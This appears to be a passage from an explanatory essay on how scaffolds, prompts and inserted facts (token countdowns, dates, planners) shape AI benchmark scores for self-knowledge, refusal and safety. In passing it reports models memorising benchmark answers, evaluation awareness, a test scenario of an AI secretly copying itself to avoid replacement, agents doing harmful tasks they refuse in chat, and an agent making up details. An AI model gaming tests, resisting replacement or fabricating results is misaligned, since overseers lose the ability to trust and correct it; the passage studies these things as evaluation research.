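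Some benchmarks label a tool as essential when the model can do without it. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to make tasks impossible by removing tools that several successful agents had all used. They examined 100 cases in which an agent still answered correctly, and in 91 of them the agent had called none of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. A model that answers from memory may be cheating on the test, but its judgement that it can answer is correct.

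### Credit for a prompted refusal

The authorship check correctly scores condition D as 0, where the program both detected the blocker and wrote the file. But the program could instead detect the blocker and add a message to the prompt saying that six of the eleven records never existed and that the agent should create infeasible.md. GPT-5.5 would then create the file, give the correct reason and meet the strict standard. The score would rise to 1 because the model wrote the file, even though the program detected the blocker in both cases.

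The check can also be too strict. A model might work out for itself that the task is impossible and reply "stop", which the program turns into a file. The model would get no credit, even though it made the judgement itself.

The source of the information about the particular task seems more important. If a scaffold adds the same reminder to every task, such as "check whether this is possible before you finish", the reminder can't indicate which tasks are blocked. An agent that refuses the blocked tasks and completes the feasible ones must have distinguished them in some other way. By contrast, a message that appears only when a file is missing alerts the model to a problem.

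The same reminder can also simply make an agent more inclined to refuse, so a test needs feasible tasks too. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions from images and instructions. Better prompting raised the refusal rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 16.5% to 93.6%. But the robot should have refused every instruction in the test, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. When Luo and colleagues added a plain instruction about refusing to their original scaffold, correct refusals rose from 61.7% to 68.3%, but completed feasible tasks fell from 68.3% to 63.3%. The model seems to have become more cautious without becoming much better at distinguishing impossible tasks from feasible ones.

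A scaffold can also bring out an ability by changing when the model considers the problem. Cheng and colleagues told every agent to check whether it had the necessary tools and to reply with a stop signal if it didn't. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B still continued with 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it only planned the work and GPT-5.5 carried it out, the rate was 4.1%. The rate changed little with other executors but a lot with a different planner, so Qwen probably deserves most of the credit for noticing the missing tools. Because the measure covers only impossible tasks, it doesn't show how often the planner would have stopped unnecessarily.

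The scaffolds in the Salesforce study are harder to assess. The joint search on Terminal-Bench first edited the system prompt and added a component called ExitFeasibilityCheck, and later added one called SafeDeclaredResourceGuard. If ExitFeasibilityCheck only prompts the model to consider feasibility before it finishes, the model still has to find the blocker. But if SafeDeclaredResourceGuard looks for required files and reports what is missing, the scaffold's code has found it. The authorship check would treat both cases alike, and Chen and colleagues say it can't rule out every way of gaming the score.

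Another way to find out how much the model contributes is to keep the scaffold and replace the model. Luo and colleagues tried the scaffold with 19 other models, and it raised correct refusals by an average of 15.3 percentage points. GPT-6-Astra went from 81.7% to 91.7%, and Mistral Large 3 from 6.7% to 16.7%. If the scaffold had been detecting the blockers and writing the refusals by itself, as in condition D, the two models should have scored similarly with it. The 75-point difference suggests that correct refusals still depend mostly on the model, although Mistral may also have been worse at following the scaffold's instructions.

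A model can deserve credit for noticing a blocker without deserving credit for deciding to look for one. If GPT-5.5 checks whether a task is possible only when the scaffold prompts it to, the model may monitor perfectly well, but the scaffold provides some of the control.

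## Facts about itself placed in the model's prompt

A program can also give a model facts about its circumstances in the prompt, such as today's date or how much more text it can process. The model can then answer questions about its situation that it would otherwise get wrong, even though its weights have not changed. A score for situational awareness may therefore reflect the model, the prompt, or both.

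### What the weights can hold

Developers can train a model to report that it is a language model and which company made it, because these facts are the same in every conversation. They can't train it to report the date, which keeps changing after training ends, or its list of tools, which differs between products that run the same weights.

| Fact | Can the weights hold it? | What the model can do without being told |
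|---|---|---|
| Being a language model, and who made it | Yes | Recall it |
| Today's date | No | Guess a date after its training data ends |
| The tools available | No | Guess from what similar products offer |
| Time spent on a task | No | Estimate it from the work recorded in the prompt |
| Tokens used so far | No | Estimate it from the length of the prompt |

Developers often supply a model's identity as text too, with a line such as "You are a helpful assistant". In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) propose tests of how well an agent keeps such an identity. In one example, the agent is told at the first step that its assigned ID is 2934 and has to give it at the fourth. The model could not have learned that number in training, so a right answer requires the program to keep the first message in the prompt or save the number elsewhere. The test therefore measures the program's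 memory as well as the model's ability to read.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

*Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* (Laine, Meinke and Evans, 2023) introduced the first version of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), the best-known test of what models know about their situation. It had two parts. SAD-influence tested whether a model could judge how it can and can't affect the world. SAD-stages tested whether it could recognise which stage of a model's life a text probably came from: pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Adding a situating prompt, which told the model that it was a language model, raised scores on SAD-influence by 9 to 21 percentage points but had mixed effects on SAD-stages.

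A larger version followed in 2024, with more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the tasks include reporting facts about oneself, recognising text one has written and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. Other questions are about influence, deployment stages and the model's own behaviour. *AwarenessBench* reproduces a question about whether replying thoughtfully to someone's messages or relying on "my charm, wit, and beauty" is the more viable way for the model to persuade them.

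The situating prompt doesn't contain the answer to that question. The model must already have learned that language models can write messages and have no looks. But a network trained to continue human writing may answer as a human writer would, unless the prompt makes clear whose abilities the question is about. Similarly, GPT-3.5 explained "wideware" only after the system prompt mentioned Andy Clark. If this is why the situating prompt helped, the knowledge that SAD-influence measures belongs mostly to the model, even though the score depends on the prompt. The situating prompt is less useful for SAD-stages, because knowing that it is a language model doesn't help the model much in telling an exam question from a customer's request.

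*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses 400 questions from the 2024 version of SAD-stages to test whether models can tell when developers are overseeing them. Some of the questions resemble evaluations and others resemble ordinary use, but all 400 are part of an evaluation. A model that correctly labels a question as typical of ordinary use has classified a text, which it could do without knowing anything about the call it is in.

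Scores have risen since 2024. TakeOverBench's web page *Situational Awareness* collects results on SAD-mini, a smaller version of the benchmark. It lists 67% for Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. DeepSeek R1, also from 2025, scored 56%. The page doesn't specify whether these models received a situating prompt, which matters because the 18-point gap between the two Claude models is within the range of gains that one added sentence produced on SAD-influence in 2023.

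*AwarenessBench* took three of its 15 tasks from SAD and tested 18 models. Its main description of the setup gives the sampling temperature and reasoning effort but mentions no situating prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 66.1, and was the only model to exceed 50 on every task. The median model did better than the 36 human participants on only one task, recognising the stage a text came from. Few people have seen much of the text that models receive at each stage, which makes that result less impressive.

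*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cautions that SAD may partly measure general ability, because SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a model has to understand a question before it can answer it. The review also warns that a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it.

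### A countdown of remaining tokens

Anthropic's servers add facts about some models to their prompts that neither the developer nor the user wrote. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the servers add the size of the context window to the system prompt of four of its models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. After each tool call, they add the number of tokens used and the number left, for example 35,000 used and 165,000 remaining.

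In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic explained that it trains Claude to use the figure, and compared a model without it to a cooking show contestant without a clock. The resulting ability comes from both the program, which supplies the figure, and training, which has changed the weights so that the model uses the figure when planning its work.

Many newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, don't receive this text automatically. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional replacement. A developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message, and the servers insert a running countdown. The model can overrun the budget because only a separate limit cuts off its output. A model with the same weights can therefore be given an accurate figure for its remaining allowance in one product and no figure in another.

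The countdown can also be wrong. Suppose a model has used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget when the developer's program replaces the conversation with a short summary. The servers keep no record of the tokens already used, so the developer has to tell them that 83,000 remain. If she forgets, the countdown starts again from 128,000, and the model will probably report having 45,000 more tokens left than it does.

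### Taking the clock away

Anthropic's guides don't include an experiment with the budget text removed, but two studies from 2026 varied similar information. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents how many minutes they had spent on a task they had just finished. The study used 23 tasks for each of three agents: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The run records contained many clues to the elapsed time, such as log timestamps and the duration of each tool call.

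With the clues present, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. The researchers also removed the models' hidden reasoning at the same time, so the missing clues may not explain the whole change. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions, which leave little work to judge by. On the other tasks, the factors without clues were 1.7 for Sol, 2.0 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra, so the agents could still infer a fair amount from the work itself.

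Sol always gave a number, however poor its evidence. When given no clues, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies and Fable gave none in eight, so the researchers asked again for a best estimate. These replies weren't necessarily admissions of ignorance, but if Astra declined because it could no longer tell, it recognised a limit that Sol didn't. The scaffold can't have supplied any such recognition by stating the time, because the researchers had removed that information. The reported error doesn't capture any such recognition either, because it is based on the estimates Astra gave when pressed.

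The agents had no finished record to consult when they predicted how long a task would take. Their forecasts missed by typical factors of 2.6 to 3.8 and were usually too high. Being able to check the time as they worked didn't guarantee that agents could control how long they worked, either. When asked to work for a set period, Astra stopped within 5% of that time in 63% of its runs, and Fable did so in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. Khan and Lipizzi likewise found no benefit from telling models that their earlier messages would disappear.

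The number of tokens in a prompt is a different sort of fact, because the model has the whole prompt and only has to estimate its length. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to do this for 50 prompts. On longer prompts, the models tended to repeat the same few figures, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often guessed too low. Inserting a correct count partway through the prompt improved the estimates, more so when the count was closer to the end. This is partly because the task becomes easier: a count inserted three-quarters of the way through leaves only the last quarter to estimate.

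Some of this information may exist inside the network without reaching the model's answers. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1 couldn't detect the length of its own reasoning. Another study examined smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and found reliable internal estimates of how far their reasoning had progressed. For such models, a token count in the prompt may make up for a failure to use information they already have.

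### Supplying a fact or prompting its use

A sentence added to the prompt can improve a model's score by giving it information it couldn't have known, or by getting it to use information it already had. One way to tell these apart is to check whether the sentence contains the answer. If the prompt includes "165,000 remaining" and the question is how many tokens remain, a right answer shows only that the model can read the number in the prompt. Another way is to replace the fact with an instruction that contains no new information and see how much of the improvement is left.

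*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) came close to this second test. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this rule. The chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the agents learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when they also received the remaining seconds at every turn. It reached a deal in at least 98% when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so the model could negotiate well enough.

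The countdown might have informed the agents or just hurried them. To find out, the researchers replaced it with a reminder that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to act urgently. The agents made even more deals than they had with the countdown, although they were no longer told how many seconds were left.

In a later experiment, they told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time for themselves before each move, without a clock:

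| Model | Time limit given once | Instruction to track the time | Remaining time given each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1, chat version | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

For GPT-5.1, the instruction worked better than the countdown. The agents had the time limit, the speaking rate and every earlier message, so they could estimate much of the elapsed time. It seems the model already had enough information but needed to be told to use it. However, the urgent reminder also worked, so the instruction may have made the agents hurry without improving their estimates.

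GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the instruction and much better with the countdown, so the program was keeping track of time, which the model didn't do even when told to. GPT-4.1 was in between. A developer who saw only the first and last columns would conclude that all three models benefit from knowing the time, and would miss that GPT-5.1 may not need to be told it.

Other studies change the facts and the instructions together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built a program that adds the number of tool calls used and remaining after every search. Accuracy on a set of difficult web-research questions rose from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the program also included an instruction to make the best use of resources, and it began with advice on how to search with different amounts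 of budget left. Testing whether the numbers mattered would require running the agents with the advice alone.

### Several models answering about themselves

The text that helps a model describe itself can also come from other models. Liu and colleagues' survey describes AwareXtend, a benchmark with multiple-choice questions about a model's capabilities and mission, along with emotion, culture and other perspectives. Several models vote on an answer or debate it. The survey reports that reasoning together can improve "introspective awareness", meaning a model's knowledge of its own identity, capabilities and objectives.

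This use of "introspective" is looser than in the example of the sleeping man and the thermometer, where the word implied better access than an outsider has. If the question is whether a language model can taste food, every participant has learned the same answer, so a vote can correct one model's slip without the others having any access to that model. But they can help determine whether this particular model tends to miscount working days only if they have seen its work or share the weakness. If they share the weakness, they may agree on a wrong answer, as when ten samples from one model all contain the same error.

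It is also unclear whose self-knowledge the group's score measures. If three different models vote on which company made "you", each could answer correctly about itself and be outvoted by the other two. On questions with the same answer for every language model, the score measures the group's knowledge of language models in general. A single model deserves credit for what it learned from a debate only if it can answer correctly by itself afterwards.

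### Known for the length of a call

People can come to know something by being told it. A hotel guest knows her room number once the receptionist tells her, and she can then find her room, give the number to a friend and notice if her key has the wrong number on it. A model told that it has 165,000 tokens left can likewise report the figure, judge whether a long file will fit and shorten its plan if it won't. Until the call ends, the model knows, in the functional sense, how many tokens it has left, and it will know in the next call if the program includes the figure again. It has a much better claim to knowledge than the model in the security-alert experiment, which never received the accurate record its guard kept.

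A model may know today's date in one call because the prompt states it, yet have no general ability to keep track of dates. If its score on date questions disappears when that sentence is removed, the score describes the deployment and not the model's general ability. A developer who moves the model to a program that doesn't supply the date will lose the right answers but keep whatever skill the model has at using a date once it has one.

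That skill is the part to credit to the model, and false information would be a good test of it. An experimenter could put last year's date in the system prompt and give the model a document that mentions later events. A model that repeats the date has read its prompt correctly, while one that points out the conflict has checked a claim about its own situation against other evidence. The restarted countdown would also work, because a full budget next to a summary of several hours of work gives the model a reason to doubt the figure even if no one has told it to.

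## One model, several scaffolds: what a reported score describes

A model's score on date questions can depend on a single sentence in its prompt. Researchers can test how much a score depends on the whole scaffold by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and the questions fixed. Most studies of this kind measure success or safety instead of self-knowledge, but it is just as hard to say whether their scores describe the model or the model with its scaffold.

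### Three scaffolds for five models

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models 53 of its easiest questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each. Every model worked in three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools.
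- In planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles. It plans the task, carries out the steps, and reviews progress to decide whether to finish or revise.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then receives the plan and carries it out.

The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
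|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. That was true of the Claude models on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 84% with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct, possibly because a model has to be fairly capable to benefit from an elaborate scaffold. Haiku got only 22.6% of the easier questions right with planner-then-executor, about 23 points below its best result.

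The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agents also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and they had no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus did about equally well in both, so the difference in tools may explain much of Opus's gap.

Even so, the choice of scaffold can change which model looks better. With ReAct, GPT-5.5 scored about 76% on the harder questions, 20 points more than Opus. With planner-actor-rater, it scored about 78%, six points less than Opus if failed attempts are left out and about eight points more if they count as wrong. Starace calls scores from one scaffold "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties".

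One result is closer to monitoring. On the harder questions, agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. Planner-then-executor did nearly as well as planner-actor-rater without a rater to spot problems, so the improvement over ReAct is hard to credit to the rater. Both of these scaffolds also gave more right answers overall than ReAct, which would raise their figures here even if they were no better at handling errors.

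### A scaffold that lowered the score

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. It varied how much material the agent had to read while keeping each task the same. With 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of 75 runs in a plain ReAct loop, but 26.7% in Claude Agent, Anthropic's own scaffold.

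That is a difference of five or six runs, which could be chance, but the records suggest a cause. Claude Agent lets the model start subagents, which are further calls that work on parts of the task. Opus couldn't use this feature properly. It started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, used up much of its context, had to do the work itself, and eventually made up some of the details.

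Opus did improve with a different addition, the ability to write code that called the tools and returned only the final result. It completed 40.0% of the runs with the researchers' version of this feature and 49.3% with Anthropic's, so a description such as "Opus with programmatic tool calling" doesn't identify a single score.

After each tool call, Zeng and colleagues also told models how much context they had left. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 10.7% to 4.0%, or from eight successful runs to three. A model may not benefit from accurate information about its own situation if it responds badly to it.

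### When the scaffold changes the question

The GAIA and LOCA-bench tasks require tools, so neither study includes a bare model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used questions a model can answer in a single call. Six models answered 2,617 questions directly and in three scaffolds. One scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. Another added a critic call, after which the model could revise its answer once. In the third, map-reduce, the model split each question into smaller ones, separate calls answered those, and a final call combined the results.

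Gringras registered the design in advance, though the sycophancy questions came later, in an addendum, because the original ones turned out to test something else. Of 62,808 answers, 60,112 were usable. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. The rate was 0.8 points lower with ReAct, 0.8 points lower with the critic and 7.3 points lower with map-reduce. The last of these averages combines very different results:

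| Test | Safe or correct answers, direct | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 83.5% | −19.3 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 90.8% | about −8 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 33.8% | +0.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing only harmful requests) | 74.5% | +8.4 |

Much of the fall on the first two tests seems to have come from missing answer options. Both tests are multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the smaller questions rarely received the options. When Gringras restored them for 200 questions from these tests, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The lower scores do describe how the models perform with this scaffold, but they are weak evidence that it made the models less truthful or more biased.

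The small change in sycophancy is an average of large changes in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to 2.4.

The critic's small average effect is misleading too. When a BBQ passage contained the answer, the critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. When the passage didn't contain it, so the right answer was that nobody could tell, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic's prompt included an instruction to look for bias, and the models became more likely to say that nobody could tell, even when the passage contained the answer.

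As a control, Gringras used 500 factual questions about AI from a test of models' self-awareness, including one on whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. No scaffold significantly lowered these scores. But under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and the switches nearly cancelled out. A model can therefore get nearly the same score for knowledge about itself while answering many of the questions differently.

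### Asking a model what its agent would do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare model's answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on it will behave. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent might come across the replacement in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it anything. They describe four differences:

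- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the important facts in a few sentences. An agent has to find them in a large amount of other material, or infer them.
- **Outputs.** The bare model usually picks from a few options, while the agent puts together its own plan from small actions that may each look harmless.
- **Interactions.** The bare model replies once. The agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts over many steps.
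- **Internal processing.** A scaffold supplies memory and prompts the model to plan, which changes how it reasons before it acts.

Their best evidence comes from comparing the same model in chat and as an agent. Several studies found that models acting as agents often carry out harmful requests that they refuse in chat. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

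Some of their other evidence shows only that scaffolds add abilities. For example, a model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about dates, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. This doesn't show that the bare model's answers would have predicted its behaviour poorly. They also suggest that people would have little reason to develop scaffolds if such answers could predict what scaffolds do, but people develop scaffolds to get more work done, and would still do so if a questionnaire predicted the results perfectly.

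*Safety Under Scaffolding* tests part of the argument. ReAct and the critic added steps and changed how the model reasoned, but kept the original question and its options, and average scores hardly changed. Map-reduce changed the input to most of the model calls, and the average fell much more. This suggests that inputs matter more than extra processing. However, the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs, and in the rest the scaffold called the model only once. Every scaffold also ended by answering a test question, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes an agent different from a model on its own.

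The KAware benchmark provides more direct evidence about self-knowledge. GPT-5.5's correct statements that it did not need a tool poorly predicted whether it then called one.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is still open, and they accept that questionnaires may be valid for bare models in chat. Asking a model about its limits directly tests whether it can describe them. Their objection applies to concluding from good answers that an agent will respect those limits.

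They also suggest validating a questionnaire by training models to have a known dangerous tendency, then checking whether the questionnaire detects it across different scaffolds. To test self-knowledge the same way, researchers could train a model to be bad at counting working days, ask it about its weaknesses, and see whether agents built on it check their date functions more often.

### A planner that rarely calls the model

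A scaffold can also be run without the model. Jung and Son (2026) did this in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, using a version of the game Battleship. The player has 40 shots to hit 14 ship squares on a 64-square board and may ask up to 15 questions, but some of the information it receives is wrong. Each player in the table played 54 games.

| Player | Turns on which it called a language model | Games won |
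|---|---|---|
| Code that tracks where the ships are likely to be | None | 50.0% |
| The same code with planning | None | 74.1% |
| Planning and reflection, both by code | None | 55.6% |
| Planning and reflection, with some revisions by a small Gemma model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | All | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | All | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | All | 77.8% |

Planning added 24.1 points without any language model. The later version with reflection also changed the rules for asking questions, so its fall to 55.6% can't be attributed to reflection alone. Under the same rules but without reflection, the score was 57.4%, so reflection made little difference overall, though it raised the score on some boards and lowered it on others.

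The scaffold decides when to revise its strategy by using a number called "model confidence". It sounds like the language model's confidence, but ordinary code calculates it from recent errors:

*c* = 1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2

Here *e*₁ is a running average of the program's prediction errors, and *e*₂ of its calibration errors. If *c* stays low for at least two turns and a simulated revision looks better than the current strategy, the program may revise that strategy. The version that never calls a language model calculates *c* in the same way. Someone who read only that the agent "revises its strategy when model confidence is low" could easily credit the language model with monitoring that the program does without it.

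The 4.3% measures how often the program called the model, not how much the model contributed, since a rare call could decide a game. Here the calls didn't produce more wins, but that result applies to one small model in a scaffold that seldom called it. GPT-5-mini won two more games by itself than the planning code did, and nobody tested it as the reviser.

Jung and Son argue that we can measure what a part contributes only if we can remove it without changing the others. If one prompt asks a model to plan, reflect and revise, deleting the instruction to reflect may also change how the model plans. They are right that separate parts make the measurement possible, but how much a part contributes can still depend on the rest of the system.

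### Dividing the credit for 90 points

Suppose a self-knowledge test has 100 tasks. An agent makes one mistake in each task and earns a point for every mistake it reports. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Bare model | With scaffold | Added by the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Weak model | 25 | 85 | 60 |
| Added by the stronger model | 20 | 5 | |

The scaffold adds 45 points to the strong model and 60 to the weak one. Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 20 points without the scaffold and only 5 with it.

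The strong model with its scaffold scores 65 points more than the bare weak model. If a developer switches to the strong model first, the model accounts for 20 of those points and the scaffold for 45. If she adds the scaffold first, the scaffold accounts for 60 and the model for 5. The Shapley values, which average the two orders, are 12.5 points for the model and 52.5 for the scaffold. This averaging rule is consistent, but starting from a different weak model would give a different split.

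It is unclear whether the model matters less inside the scaffold. Using the stronger model reduces the number of missed mistakes from 75 to 55 (27%) without the scaffold, and from 15 to 10 (33%) with it. The reduction with the scaffold is smaller in absolute terms but slightly larger as a share of the mistakes that remain.

The model and the scaffold may catch the same mistakes. If the scaffold's tests alone catch 80 of the 100, and each model catches its usual share of the other 20, the weak model adds 5 and the strong one adds 9. The totals are 85 and 89, almost exactly those in the table. The strong model adds only 9 because fewer mistakes are left for it to find, not because it has become worse at noticing them. It would also have caught about 36 of the 80 that the tests catch. Either the tests or the model would have been enough to catch those 36, so switching off one of them can't show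 which should get the credit.

The same table could describe a very different scaffold, one that has no tests and simply calls the model again with a reminder to look for mistakes. The model would then have found all 90 itself, and the scaffold would have supplied only the extra call and the reminder. The four scores can't distinguish these cases, but running the scaffold's tests without a model could.

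### Which score to use

The bare scores of 45 and 25 are the best evidence of what the weights can do without help. They also depend on the wording of the prompt, as the situating prompt showed, so they are not fixed properties of the weights.

Someone choosing a finished product should compare the scores of 90 and 85. If the weak model is much cheaper, five more missed mistakes in every hundred may be acceptable. But she would need to test again if the company changed the scaffold, even if the model stayed the same. For an agent that uses tools, she should also prefer a test of what it does over a questionnaire about what it would do.

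None of the four numbers measures what the model might do with a better scaffold. The highest score so far shows only what it can do with the scaffolds already tried. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats its own published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. A search for better scaffolds raised GPT-5.5's rate of proper refusals from 45.3% to 93.8% without changing its weights, so a first result can be far below what such a search finds, at least on the tasks used in the search.

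A high score with a scaffold shows that the system can do at least that well, but the model may not be able to by itself, since the Battleship code won most of its games without any language model. To find out how much of a score of 90 the scaffold could get alone, a developer could run it with random replies in place of the model's.
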